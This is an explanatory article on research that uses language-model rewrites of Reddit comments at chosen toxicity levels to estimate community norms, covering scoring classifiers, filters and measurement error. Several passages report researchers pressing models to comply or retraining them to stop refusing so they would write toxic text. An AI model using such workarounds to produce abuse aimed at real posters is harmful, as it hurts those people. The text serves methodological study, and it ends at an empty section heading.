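# Using AI-written toxic versions of comments to measure how online communities react

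## What are toxic variants of comments, and what are they meant to reveal?

A toxic variant is a real online comment that a language model has rewritten to sound ruder or more aggressive while keeping its meaning. Researchers use these variants to estimate how an online community reacts to toxicity. They give the original (the seed comment) and the variant to a second model, which predicts how many votes each would get from the community's members, who never see the variant. The difference between the two predictions serves as a measure of what members approve of.

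The fullest example is *VALUESCOPE* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of 13 Reddit communities. Its method, also called ValueScope, covers six aspects of tone and style: supportiveness (with toxicity as its opposite), politeness, sarcasm, humour, formality and verbosity. The communities deal with gender, politics, science and finance, and their manners differ considerably. For example, r/askscience has strict rules for discussing science, while r/wallstreetbets is a trading forum known for profanity.

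### Communities, votes and net score

Reddit consists of many thousands of communities called subreddits, whose names begin with "r/". Each has its own topic, moderators, rules and norms (Weld, Zhang and Althoff, 2022, *What Makes Online Communities ‘Better’?*). Users post links or text, other users comment underneath, and readers vote each comment up or down. A comment's net score is its upvotes minus its downvotes.

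Park and colleagues treat a comment's net score as the community's judgment of it. This is convenient because votes are available for millions of comments without a survey. But the net score doesn't show how divided readers were. A comment with 2 upvotes and no downvotes has the same score as one with 101 upvotes and 99 downvotes, although readers were almost evenly split on the second.

Researchers can also study a community's values by reading its rules or surveying its members. However, moderators write the rules, usually without asking anyone else. Weld and colleagues surveyed 2,769 people about 2,151 subreddits. They describe the approach as time-consuming and expensive, and they had to exclude subreddits with fewer than 15 responses from their analysis. One of the nine values in the survey was safety, which they define as the absence of offensive or harassing behaviour. Members of the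 same community disagreed 47.4% more about safety than about the other values, so a single number for a community's attitude to toxicity is an average over people who may want quite different things.

### What counts as toxic

Researchers do not agree on a definition of toxicity. A common one comes from Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on toxicity detection, and covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2023), in *On the definition of toxicity in NLP*, object that this definition provides no way to measure toxicity and relies on terms whose meanings vary between cultures. They also point out that researchers apply the labels "toxic", "hateful", "offensive" and "abusive" to effectively the same data. Context makes toxicity harder still to define. In one of their examples, the word "nice" meant "foolish"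 in the fourteenth century, so a detector for letters of that period should flag it.

Berezin and colleagues propose defining toxic speech as speech that causes stress because it breaks the accepted morality and norms of communication in its context. One could measure the stress directly, through hormones or heart rate, or at larger scale by looking for negative responses from other people. This may be a reasonable way to build a detector, but it would be circular in a study of how communities react to toxicity. If a comment counted as toxic because the community responded badly to it, no community could turn out to like toxic comments.

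Park and colleagues avoid most of this problem by fixing the definition in advance, on a five-level scale that runs from very toxic to very supportive:

- Very toxic comments are aggressive, attack the original poster or others, and use extremely inappropriate language.
- Somewhat toxic comments are rude, unfriendly or disrespectful, and would make a normal reader a little uncomfortable.
- Neutral comments are neither toxic nor supportive, and are usually short. The example given is "Coffee and music".
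- Somewhat supportive comments are respectful and constructive, and usually make an effort to answer the question.
- Very supportive comments are extremely positive and encouraging.

These definitions still require someone to judge what makes a normal reader uncomfortable, but they don't depend on how the particular community reacts. Using them to measure that community's reaction is therefore not circular.

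ValueScope's toxicity scale combines two different qualities, grading hostility in its lower half and warmth and helpfulness in its upper half. If a community prefers very supportive comments to very toxic ones, its members may dislike insults, enjoy encouragement, or simply want their questions answered. ValueScope also has a separate politeness scale, whose lowest level ("very rude") covers disrespectful and offensive language and so overlaps heavily with toxicity. ValueScope's results about toxicity depend on how this scale defines it, and a different definition could give different results.

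### Jackson's return potential model

Long before language models, Jackson (1963), in *A Conceptual and Measurement Model for Norms and Roles*, proposed representing a social norm as a curve. (The paper appeared in print in 1966, the date later work cites.) The horizontal axis shows the amount of one kind of behaviour, and the vertical axis shows how strongly other group members would approve or disapprove of each amount. In the term "return potential", the "return" is the approval or disapproval a person gets for acting, and it is "potential" because the curve describes the situation before anyone has acted.

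Jackson used a questionnaire to plot the curve. In a study of authority in four state mental hospitals, staff read short imaginary situations. In one, a patient whose wife is visiting asks his psychiatrist whether he can go home with her on a three-day leave. The staff rated six possible responses, each more authoritative than the last, on a nine-point scale from high approval to high disapproval. The average rating of each response gave one point on the curve. Later work has used the same procedure. For *Using Jackson's Return Potential Model to Explore the Normativeness of Recycling*, for example, experts and university students rated different levels of recycling. In all such surveys, respondents judge every degree of the behaviour, including degrees they may never have witnessed.

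ValueScope focuses mainly on two features of the curve. The point of maximum return, the curve's highest point, marks the behaviour that the group regards as ideal. The potential return difference is total reward (all the approval above the zero line) minus total punishment (all the disapproval below it). A positive difference suggests that the group steers its members mainly by reward, and a negative one suggests that it relies more on punishment.

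Suppose two communities rate comments on a five-level scale, from −4 (strong disapproval) to +4 (strong approval).

| Level of the comment | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Very toxic | −3 | +1 |
| Somewhat toxic | −1 | +2 |
| Neutral | +1 | +1 |
| Somewhat supportive | +3 | 0 |
| Very supportive | +2 | −2 |
| Total reward | 6 | 4 |
| Total punishment | 4 | 2 |
| Potential return difference | 2 | 2 |

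Community A has its point of maximum return at "somewhat supportive" and Community B at "somewhat toxic", but their potential return differences are identical. This number alone therefore cannot show whether a community likes toxicity. A positive value could come from a community that punishes gushing praise and rewards mild insults, so one has to look at the shape of the curve.

Jackson derived several other measures from the same curve. The range of tolerable behaviour is the stretch of the horizontal axis where approval is above zero. Intensity is the curve's average distance from zero, in either direction, and shows how much the group cares (2.0 for Community A and 1.2 for Community B). Crystallization is how much members agree. Because a group can agree perfectly that it does not care, Jackson looked for both high intensity and high crystallization before concluding that a norm exists.

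Park and colleagues keep Jackson's curve but replace the questionnaire with predicted votes. Zero means indifference on Jackson's curve, but the main ValueScope curves plot each variant's change in predicted approval relative to its seed comment, so zero there means "as popular as the original". If a seed comment has a predicted score of 6 and its variant has a predicted score of 4, the variant is below the zero line, even though it is still predicted to get more upvotes than downvotes.

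### Why real comments are not enough

As a baseline, Park and colleagues plotted the average net score that existing Reddit comments received at each level of toxicity. These curves don't isolate the effect of toxicity, because toxic and civil comments also differ in many other ways. They appear under different posts and at different times, and they come from different people. Statisticians call such a difference a confounder when it also affects the outcome, which here is the net score.

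Timing alone can reverse the apparent effect of toxicity on a comment's score. Imagine a community where civil comments score 30 on average if they arrive early in a discussion and 3 if they arrive late, and where toxicity always lowers a comment's score by 2 points. Suppose that 80% of the toxic comments arrive early, because angry people reply quickly, but only 20% of the civil ones do. The toxic comments then average 22.6 points and the civil ones 8.4. Anyone who compared the averages would conclude that toxicity raises a comment's score by about 14 points, when it actually lowers it by 2.

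Comparing only comments that appeared under the same post in the same hour helps account for timing and topic, but the comments still differ in what they say. Insults tend to accompany disagreement, so voters may be punishing the opinion more than the tone.

This sort of adjustment also needs enough comments of both kinds, which some communities lack. Park and colleagues found that comments in r/shittyaskscience, a parody of r/askscience, are mostly sarcastic, while those in r/askscience itself are mostly serious, so each community has few comments of the other kind to compare. The same gap probably exists for toxicity wherever moderators are strict. They delete the worst comments, and ValueScope's vote data exclude deleted comments, so the toxic comments that remain are likely to be the milder or funnier ones.

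### The method in one pass

A variant supplies the missing comparison: the same remark, under the same post, at the same moment, in a different tone. Park and colleagues present it as a stand-in for the hypothetical acts in Jackson's model. The language model receives a seed comment, the title of the post and a definition of the desired level, and it writes one version for each of the five levels. Filters throw out the unusable ones. A toxicity scorer then places the seed and each remaining variant on the toxic–supportive scale. An approval predictor estimates the net score of both, given the same post title and the same time of posting. This predictor is a fine-tuned model, meaning that the researchers took an existing language model and trained it further on a narrower set of data, in this case one community's past comments and their votes. For each pair, the researchers calculate two differences:

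- change in level = level of the variant − level of the seed
- change in approval = predicted score of the variant − predicted score of the seed

Averaged over many pairs, these differences trace out the return potential curve.

Park and colleagues illustrate the steps with formality instead of toxicity. The seed comment is "ty!", and the language model rewrites it as "thank you". The formality score rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the predicted net score rises from 2 to 5. Both comments express gratitude in the same context, so they attribute the 3-point gain to the 0.2 increase in formality. A toxic variant works the same way. If the seed were "Check the fuse first" and the variant "Did you seriously not check the fuse first?", a fall in the predicted score would be evidence that the community dislikes that tone.

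Even rewriting "ty!" as "thank you" changes more than formality. It triples the length, which ValueScope uses to measure verbosity, a separate dimension. It also drops the exclamation mark, which removes some of the enthusiasm. Unintended changes like these raise the first doubt about the method, which is whether the variants keep the meaning of the seed, reach the intended level of toxicity, and otherwise read like something a community member might have written.

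No one voted on "thank you"; a model trained on human comments predicted its score of 5. Researchers most need the variants where toxic comments are scarce, but the model also had few toxic comments to learn from there. It is an open question how well such predictions reflect the reactions of real people.

The remaining doubt is ethical, and better models would not remove it. Measuring reactions to toxicity this way requires producing abusive text in bulk, some of it aimed at people who wrote real posts. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the benefit to moderators and platform developers outweighs the risk. Whether the text should be produced at all depends on how large that benefit is, which depends partly on whether the measurements can be trusted.

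## How is a comment rewritten to a chosen level of toxicity, and how is the level measured?

Park and colleagues drew 50,000 seed comments from each of their 13 communities and passed them to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that anyone can download. Producing five versions of each seed took 3.25 million requests for the toxic–supportive scale alone, including 1.3 million for toxic text.

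### Writing the variants

Each request included the seed, the post title, the level definitions, and instructions to change the style but keep the content and to write like an ordinary Reddit user, with occasional mistakes. The title supplies context that short comments lack. For example, "Coffee and music" makes sense under "What gets you through a bad week?" but is hard to interpret on its own. The request left out the body of the post and the other replies, so a variant can still miss the point of a comment that responds to one of them.

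The definitions also conflict with the instruction to keep the content. A model that follows them closely will cut a comment down to make it neutral, add advice to make it supportive, and add disagreement to make it toxic, since very toxic comments include those "outright judging that others are wrong". Voters could react to any of these changes, regardless of the tone.

A later project that shares several researchers with ValueScope spells out what a clean rewrite would have to achieve. Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, set three conditions. Let y be the seed comment and y′ its variant, written to have level l of some attribute a, such as supportiveness. Let s(y) stand for the comment's meaning and A(y) for how much of an attribute it has. Then:

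- The meaning stays the same: s(y′) ≈ s(y).
- The attribute reaches the requested level: Aₐ(y′) ≈ l.
- Every other attribute k stays where it was: Aₖ(y′) ≈ Aₖ(y) for all k ≠ a.

Li and colleagues wrote the variants with a version of Llama 3 that has 405 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as ValueScope's model has. They took 100 comments from each of 680 subreddits and asked the model to rewrite each comment at five levels of each attribute, which gave 340,000 variants per attribute. Five versions of a comment form ten pairs, so each attribute had 680,000 pairs in which one version should show more of the attribute than the other. They used these pairs to train a small model for each of 19 attributes.

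The small model gives each comment a score r, and training penalises it more when it scores a pair in the wrong order. The penalty for a pair is −log σ(r_high − r_low), where r_high and r_low are the scores of the versions written to the higher and lower levels, and σ turns any number into a probability. If the higher version scores 2 points more than the lower one, the penalty is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points less, the penalty is about 2.13.

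The requested level serves as the label, so no person has to label anything, but this works only if the large model actually wrote comments at the requested level. The small model for supportiveness put 99.3% of unseen pairs of comments in the expected order. The same large model wrote those test pairs, so the result shows that its levels are easy to tell apart, but people might still order them differently. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the attributes directly against human judgments.

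The published example shows how hard the conditions are to meet. It comes from a discussion of a joke about a medical symptom. The least supportive variant has 57 words and tells people to "get ur priorities straight" because the symptom is no laughing matter. The middle one has 18 words and calmly notes that the problem is common. The most supportive has 49 words, calls the joke relatable and thanks the poster for raising the subject. The tone changes as intended, but so does the meaning, because one variant criticizes the joke and another welcomes it. Both extremes are also around three times as long as the middle variant, so a community that disliked long comments would appear to dislike both hostility and warmth. One example can't show how often such changes occur, but it suggests that using a much larger model doesn't guarantee a variant that differs only in tone.

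### Refusals and softened insults

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, such as writing an insult aimed at a real person. The models rarely refuse to make a comment kinder, so most refusals occur at the toxic end of the scale, where researchers also most need rewritten comments because real ones are scarce.

In *ToxiLab* (2024), Hui and colleagues measured how much this depends on the subject. They prompted several downloadable models for hate speech and for political text targeting public figures, then calculated the share of outputs that were usable examples.

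| Model | Political text | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13B | at least 85% | at most 10% |
| Bloom, 7B | at least 60% | at most 10% |
| Falcon, 7B | at least 60% | at most 30% |
| Gemma, 7B | at least 50% | refused |
| Vicuna, 13B | at least 70% | at least 85% |
| Mistral, 7B | at least 85% | at least 85% |

These models are old, but refusals remain common in more recent tests. In *TriEval* (2026), a test of bias, toxicity and truthfulness, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Claude Haiku declined every adversarial request for harmful text, including one for a message telling someone they are worthless.

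Llama 3 8B is the same size as the model that wrote ValueScope's variants, and Mistral 7B was one of the most compliant models in *ToxiLab*. Refusal evidently depends on the request as well as the model. Rewriting an existing comment may seem less harmful than writing a new attack. Park and colleagues worked around refusals by pressing the model to comply, and Hui and colleagues did so by training theirs further. Whether researchers should do this is an ethical question that the technical results cannot settle.

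The toxicity of the seed comment also affects whether a model refuses to rewrite it. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) looks at the opposite task, making hateful text polite, and reports that models sometimes refused even this, and that the texts they refused were generally more toxic than the average in the same dataset. In the experiments in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), some models refused to edit human-written posts that contained hate speech or other offensive language.

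A hostile seed may therefore lose its supportive variants as well as its toxic ones. In a community with many hostile comments, the seeds that keep all five variants would then be milder than the community's typical comments.

Outright refusals are fairly easy to spot and remove, although this is getting harder. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of GPT-4o's 144 bare refusals had identical wording, while newer models gave more varied explanations.

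Softened text is a bigger problem because it looks like a successful variant. One of the errors in *ToxiLab* reads, "Sir, I would like to insult you, but I must remain polite." Most softening is less obvious. In *ToxiGAN*, Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026) compared ways of producing extra toxic examples for training hate-speech detectors. They found that models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 often wrote fluent text with little toxicity.

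Their evidence for this is partly indirect. One of their detectors scored 44.0 out of 100 on hateful text when trained without synthetic examples. Adding text from a small version of GPT-4.1 to the training data lowered the score to 42.7, while adding text from GPT-4o left it almost unchanged at 43.9. The researchers suspect safety training is the cause, but unrealistic toxic text could have had a similar effect. In their own system, they use a language model only for neutral text and train a separate generator to write the toxic examples.

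ValueScope measures the toxicity of each variant after the model has written it, because the model may write something milder than requested. Suppose a model is asked for a very toxic version of "Check the fuse first" and writes "You might want to check the fuse, genius." Voters might not mind this comment. If researchers relied on the requested level, the community would then seem to tolerate extreme abuse when it had only tolerated mild sarcasm. Measuring the variant places it near the middle of the scale, but leaves fewer variants at the toxic end.

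### Turning comparisons into a score

Asking GPT-4 to judge everything would have been too expensive. Park and colleagues ran at least 20 million comparisons for each topic and dimension, and at their price of 3.75 cents each, GPT-4 would have cost $750,000 every time. Instead, they bought a small number of GPT-4 judgments and trained a much cheaper model to imitate them:

1. GPT-3.5 rated 10,000 comments from each community on the five-level scale.
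2. The researchers sampled ten comments at each level from each community. This gave 150 comments per topic, or 200 for finance, which has four communities instead of three.
3. They formed 1,250 random pairs from these comments, and GPT-4 labelled which comment in each pair was more supportive.
4. They trained DeBERTa, a small model suited to classifying text, to reproduce GPT-4's choices.

Park and colleagues repeated this for each combination of four topics and five dimensions, which produced 20 classifiers. Verbosity needed only a character count, not a classifier. They chose comparisons over direct scores because they thought a small model would struggle to learn a numerical scale from so little data.

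The 1,250 labels cover only 150 or 200 different comments. In a topic with three communities, GPT-3.5 rated just 30 of those comments "very toxic". All the labeled comments were real, whereas most of the text the classifier later scored was machine-written.

The classifier's choices become a score through the win rate:

win rate = comparisons won ÷ comparisons made

A comment wins a comparison when the classifier picks it as the more supportive of the two. In this example, the classifier compares five replies to someone whose lamp has stopped working, each against the other four. The third column shows the result if the classifier is always right, and the last column shows the average result if it is right 78% of the time.

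| Comment | Wins | Win rate | Expected win rate at 78% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only an idiot forgets the fuse" | 0 of 4 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| "Did you seriously not check the fuse first?" | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| "Check the fuse first" | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "I'd check the fuse first, it's often that" | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| "Great question! Check the fuse first, you've got this" | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

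Going from the third reply to the second lowers the win rate from 0.50 to 0.25, so the change in level is −0.25.

Park and colleagues prove that the win rate ranks comments in their true order, provided that every choice is correct and every comment is compared with every other. The win rate doesn't measure how far apart the comments are. If the first reply were a death threat, its win rate would still be 0. The score also depends on which other comments are in the pool. Replacing the two friendliest replies with gross insults would raise the score of "Check the fuse first" from 0.50 to 1.00, with no change to its wording. A score of 0.5 therefore marks the middle of the pool, which a reader may or may not call neutral.

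### How often the classifier agrees with people

To check the labels, three graduate students in linguistics and language technology compared pairs of real comments. They knew the subreddits and had practised with the definitions. The researchers used 150 pairs for gender and 100 for each other topic, took the majority answer and threw out pairs that were too hard to judge. The figures below give the students' agreement on the toxic–supportive scale as Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

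| Topic | Agreement between people (kappa) | GPT-4's match with people | Classifier's match with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.77 | 92% | 80% |
| Politics | 0.44 | 74% | 73% |
| Science | 0.75 | 82% | 79% |
| Finance | 0.40 | 85% | 78% |

If both answers are equally common, a kappa of 0.40 means two people agree on about 70% of pairs, and 0.77 means about 88%. Politics and finance are therefore difficult for people too, and no classifier could match everyone's judgment there. On gender, people agreed well and GPT-4 did almost as well as one could hope, but the small classifier that imitates it scored 12 percentage points lower.

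Guessing would give 50%, so 73% to 80% is a real but modest success. The figures may also be slightly too high, because Park and colleagues trained several versions of each classifier and kept the one that did best on these same human-labelled pairs, and a version can do best partly by luck. With only about 100 pairs per topic, each figure has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 8 percentage points, so the differences between topics may be due to chance.

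### What the errors do to the scale

Wrong choices squeeze scores toward the middle. The simplest case assumes that the classifier is right 78% of the time on every pair, however different the two comments are, and that its mistakes are independent. A comment with a true win rate of w then wins 78% of the comparisons it should win and 22% of those it should lose:

expected win rate = 0.78w + 0.22(1 − w) = 0.22 + 0.56w

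The scale from 0 to 1 now fits between 0.22 and 0.78, as in the last column of the lamp example. Comments keep their order on average, but any change in level looks 56% as large as it is. The return potential curve becomes narrower and about 1.8 times as steep.

How much the measured change shrinks also depends on accuracy. If the figures in the table are right, a true change of 0.5 would be measured as about 0.30 in the gender communities and 0.23 in the political ones. Comparing the steepness of curves across topics could then mislead, because the curves could differ even if members reacted to toxicity in the same way.

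In practice, the classifier probably makes most of its mistakes on close pairs, such as "Check the fuse first" and "I'd check the fuse first". It should seldom rate "Only an idiot forgets the fuse" as less toxic than the cheerful reply. The ends of the real scale are therefore likely to be less distorted than this calculation suggests.

Limited sampling also adds random error. Comparing hundreds of thousands of comments with one another would take far too long, so Park and colleagues compared each with randomly chosen others, at least 30 times. A comment that happens to be compared with mostly mild ones will look more toxic than it is. If the draws are independent, the standard error (the typical size of this random error) after 30 comparisons is √(w(1 − w)/30), where w is the comment's win rate. That is 0.09 in the middle of the scale, so a score there could easily be off by 0.18 in either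 direction, and about 0.05 at a win rate of 0.1 or 0.9.

A change in level is the difference between two such scores, one for the seed and one for the variant, and its standard error near the middle of the scale is about 0.13. In the example where "ty!" became "thank you", formality rose from 0.2 to 0.4, a difference that chance could produce with only 30 comparisons per comment. Any single pair is therefore weak evidence, but averages over thousands of pairs are far more stable.

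Averaging doesn't remove the problem completely, because researchers use the noisy score to sort the pairs along the horizontal axis. Some of the pairs with the largest measured drop in supportiveness are there only because of unlucky draws. Their true change was smaller, and the voters' predicted reaction was probably smaller too, so including them makes the curve look flatter. For example, if the true changes had a standard deviation of 0.25, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.13 would reduce the slope of a straight line through the data by about a fifth. More comparisons per comment would shrink this error but wouldn't correct the classifier's wrong choices.

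### Did the variants move in the right direction?

Park and colleagues also checked whether the rewrites matched the requests. They had two models judge 1,560 pairs of seeds and variants across all six dimensions. On the toxic–supportive scale, GPT-4o rated 95% of variants as having moved in the intended direction, compared with only 75% for ValueScope's own scorer.

The scorer's own mistakes could account for the whole gap, so the lower figure need not mean that a quarter of the variants failed. If 95% of variants moved correctly and the scorer is right 78% of the time, it would confirm 0.95 × 0.78 + 0.05 × 0.22 of them, or about 75%. This assumes that the scorer is about as accurate on machine-written text as on real comments.

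However, both judges are language models. The human comparisons covered real comments, so they provide no direct evidence about the toxicity of the variants. GPT-4o may also judge insults by the same criteria the rewriting model uses to write them. The check tests only whether toxicity changed in the requested direction, so a faintly irritated comment counts as a success even if the request was for a very toxic one. A set of toxic variants that were all much too mild would also pass, and the research on refusals gives reason to expect that failure. A more demanding test would have people place the variants on the five-level scale and would report the results for each level separately.

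### What the scorer treats as toxic

The scale mixes hostility with unhelpfulness, so the scorer does too. The bottom of the scale is "very unsupportive" in the rewriting request, but the human annotators' guidelines use "very toxic" for almost the same description. Annotators had to choose which comment was "more supportive/less toxic", as though the two always went together.

Toxicity and lack of support often don't go together. "No, that won't work" offers no support, but few people would call it toxic. "You absolute muppet, it's the fuse, try a 3-amp one" is insulting but solves the problem. Annotators choosing the better of these two must decide for themselves whether politeness matters more than help, which may be one reason agreement was low in politics and finance.

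The problem is greater when neither comment contains an insult. The choice then depends on warmth, effort or usefulness, and the classifier learns to give higher scores for those qualities. A drop from 0.5 to 0.3 on the finished scale could mean that a comment became hostile, or only that it became less helpful. A scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic", with a separate scale for support, would be better for measuring how a community reacts to abuse.

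Even a scale for toxicity alone can be inaccurate if language models supply the labels. Many earlier studies used Google's Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector that shuts down at the end of 2026, and language models are the obvious replacement. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested seven language models on news comments that people had already labelled, and all seven tended to wrongly treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity.

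Claude Haiku 5.5 was much more likely to wrongly flag a comment as toxic if it used "you" or similar words several times. Among comments that people considered non-toxic, it flagged 12% of those with no such words and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". It also flagged too many comments with "you" on Reddit.

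Such errors can reverse a conclusion. In the news comments, toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply depth according to the human labels, but rose by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. Deeper replies address someone more often, and Haiku counted that as hostility. When Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in the third person in a sample of the comments, two thirds of the false rise disappeared.

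They also prove, more generally, that errors that affect all comments alike only shrink a trend of this kind. The shrinkage factor is the share of toxic comments that the model correctly flags minus the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. With 78% accuracy on both, the factor is 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56, the same as in the win-rate calculation. Errors that depend on some feature of the comments are more dangerous because they can create or reverse a trend, even when the model's overall agreement with people is high. A labeller with a kappa of 0.9, far better than most, could still produce estimates anywhere from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

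Toxic rewriting is likely to add the word "you". For example, "Check the fuse first" might become "Did you seriously not check the fuse first?" If the scorer has the same bias, it will rate the second comment as more toxic than people would. It may also underrate friendly comments such as "you've got this". The bias could do the most harm in comparisons between communities, because people on advice forums address each other directly and people in scientific discussions usually don't.

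ValueScope may not have this problem. Yue and Vance tested other models, which judged comments one at a time, whereas GPT-4 chose between two. The published accuracy figures don't show whether ValueScope is affected, because they don't separate comments with "you" from those without. Researchers could easily check by replacing "you" with "they" in a few thousand comments and scoring them again.

A final difficulty is whose judgment the scorer should copy. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including women, Muslims and LGBTQ+ people. Members of the group under discussion and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders saw more toxicity than members did in posts about women and LGBTQ+ people, and less in posts about Asian people. Existing detectors matched the members' judgment only 63.6% of the time on average.

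Those posts were mostly machine-written statements about minorities, often with an invented conversation around them, so the exact figures may not apply to everyday rudeness on Reddit, but the same problem does. ValueScope's students knew the subreddits they were judging but did not necessarily belong to the groups that use them. A single classifier also covers r/askmen, r/askwomen and r/asktransgender. If a phrase is friendly teasing in one of these and an insult in another, the classifier will rate its toxicity incorrectly for at least one of them.

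## Which variants are discarded, and do the rest read like real comments?

Park and colleagues requested five versions of every seed comment for each of the six aspects of style, or 1.5 million variants per community and 19.5 million in total. Four filters removed a third of them, leaving about 13.1 million. The return potential curves describe only the remaining variants. If the filters discard harsh variants more often than mild ones, or keep variants that no member would write, the curves can be misleading even if both models work perfectly.

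### Preprocessing and lexical filters

The preprocessing filter deals with the seed comments, not with how well the model rewrote them. It drops:

- comments that their authors edited, since some voters may have read an earlier version
- comments that contain only a link
- comments on posts with images or video, which the models can't view
- comments collected less than a day after posting, when votes were still coming in

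In a community that mostly shares memes, leaving out image posts may make the sampled discussions more serious than the community as a whole.

The lexical filter removes refusals, stray phrases such as "My answer:" and exact copies of the seed. But sometimes an exact copy is the right answer. "Coffee and music", for example, is already neutral, so its ideal neutral version is unchanged. Because the rewriting request forbids copies and the filter would remove them, every surviving neutral version of that comment contains some needless change.

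In *SynthDetoxM*, Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) handled similar problems differently when they built a dataset of toxic comments and polite rewrites in four languages. They trained a classifier to spot refusals and discarded rewrites that were not sufficiently less toxic than the originals. They also had several models rewrite the comments and ranked the results by multiplying scores for politeness and similarity of meaning. A refusal scores low on similarity and a copy scores low on politeness, so neither ranks well.

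ValueScope's similarity filter probably catches many refusals that the lexical filter misses, since "I can't help with that" bears little resemblance to advice about a fuse. But none of the four filters checks whether the toxicity changed, so a softened insult such as "You might want to check the fuse, genius" passes all four and isn't counted as a missing toxic variant.

### The fluency filter

The fluency filter relies on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

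perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, their product is 0.001 and the perplexity is 10. The perplexity would be the same if there were 10 equally likely tokens at every step. The lowest possible value is 1, which occurs when the model assigns every token in the text a probability of 1.

Park and colleagues calculated perplexity with DialoGPT, a model trained on 140 million Reddit conversations. Real comments had a mean perplexity of 2,747 and a standard deviation of 6,860, and a variant had to fall within one standard deviation of the mean:

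- lower limit: 2,747 − 6,860 = −4,113
- upper limit: 2,747 + 6,860 = 9,607

Perplexity can't go below 1, so the lower limit never removes anything. The filter removes garbled or very odd variants, but it never removes one for being too bland.

The upper limit is also loose. When the standard deviation is 2.5 times the mean and no value can be negative, a few extreme comments must be raising both figures. Suppose nine comments have a perplexity of 100 and one has 30,000. The mean is then 3,090, the standard deviation is 8,970, and the upper limit is about 12,060, so a variant with 120 times the perplexity of a typical comment would pass. Using the logarithm of perplexity would reduce the influence of the extreme comment. In this example, the limits would be about 32 and 980, and the lower limit could then exclude some variants.

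Perplexity also depends on length, so the filter is more likely to remove a short insult in local slang than a long comment containing the same word. Suppose DialoGPT assigns a new slang insult a probability of one in 100 million and every other token a probability of 0.1. If the comment has two tokens, its perplexity is about 31,600 and the filter removes it. If it has 20 tokens, its perplexity is only about 22.

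Bland text is probably the bigger problem, because machine-written text tends to be predictable. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) compared human and machine responses to the same questions and writing tasks. For a small Llama model, median perplexity was 7.04 on the human responses, 2.60 on responses by other small models and 1.32 on its own. DialoGPT would give different numbers, especially for short Reddit comments, but if the order is the same, a typical variant has low perplexity, and ValueScope has no working limit at that end of the scale.

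Similar but weaker evidence comes from Reddit. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that comments a detector flagged as machine-assisted had lower perplexity and more words than the rest. This is partly circular, since such detectors may look for the same signs. Still, a variant such as "I find your question remarkably foolish and unhelpful" would pass the fluency filter even if few people would write it.

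### The content preservation filter

The last filter uses BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their meaning in context. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and tokens with similar meanings get similar numbers. BERTScore then finds the closest match for each token in the other text and averages the similarities:

- recall = average similarity of the seed's tokens to their closest matches in the variant
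- precision = average similarity of the variant's tokens to their closest matches in the seed
- BERTScore = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Park and colleagues scored the variants with F1, the usual version of BERTScore, and discarded any below 0.5, a minimum they chose after looking through examples. They used BERTScore because earlier research had found that it agreed well with human judgments of whether a rewrite kept its meaning. That research dealt with formality, which is an easier case because a formal rewrite can replace "ty!" with "thank you", while a toxic rewrite usually has to add something.

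The table shows how adding words to the seed "Check the fuse first" changes the score. The figures assume a similarity of 0.9 for each repeated word and 0.2 for each added word and its closest match.

| Variant | Words added | Precision | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't check the fuse first" | 1 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| "Did you seriously not check the fuse first?" | 4 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| The same advice with a 16-word tirade | 16 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

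Only the tirade scores below 0.5, although it gives the same advice as the seed, and the highest-scoring variant gives the opposite advice. Real similarities would vary from word to word, but the problem doesn't depend on the exact figures. Long additions lower a score based on matching words more than small words that reverse the meaning do.

The filter may be right to remove the tirade, because an attack on someone's intelligence is new content. It may be impossible to make a comment strongly toxic without changing its meaning. If so, a strict threshold leaves mostly mild insults, while a loose one lets in variants that differ from their seeds in more than tone.

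*‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›* (Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko, 2025) offers some evidence of this conflict. The researchers altered several models to stop them from refusing, then had them write toxic versions of a set of neutral sentences and a set of negative film reviews. They used the resulting pairs to train a small model to turn toxic text into polite text, and tested it on examples written by people.

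Training on human-made pairs gave a similarity score of 0.634. Training on pairs made from neutral sentences gave 0.619 to 0.645, but pairs made from negative reviews gave only 0.472 to 0.559. Pletenev and colleagues conclude that adding toxicity to already negative text often distorts its meaning.

However, these scores measure the output of the trained models, not the toxic rewrites. Film reviews also differ from the test sentences in subject and style, which could lower the score even if every rewrite had kept its meaning. Fluency also fell, from 0.865 to about 0.8 or less, as one would expect from such a mismatch. The result is a reason to check critical seed comments separately, but it doesn't show how often rewriting changes their meaning.

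### Which variants go missing

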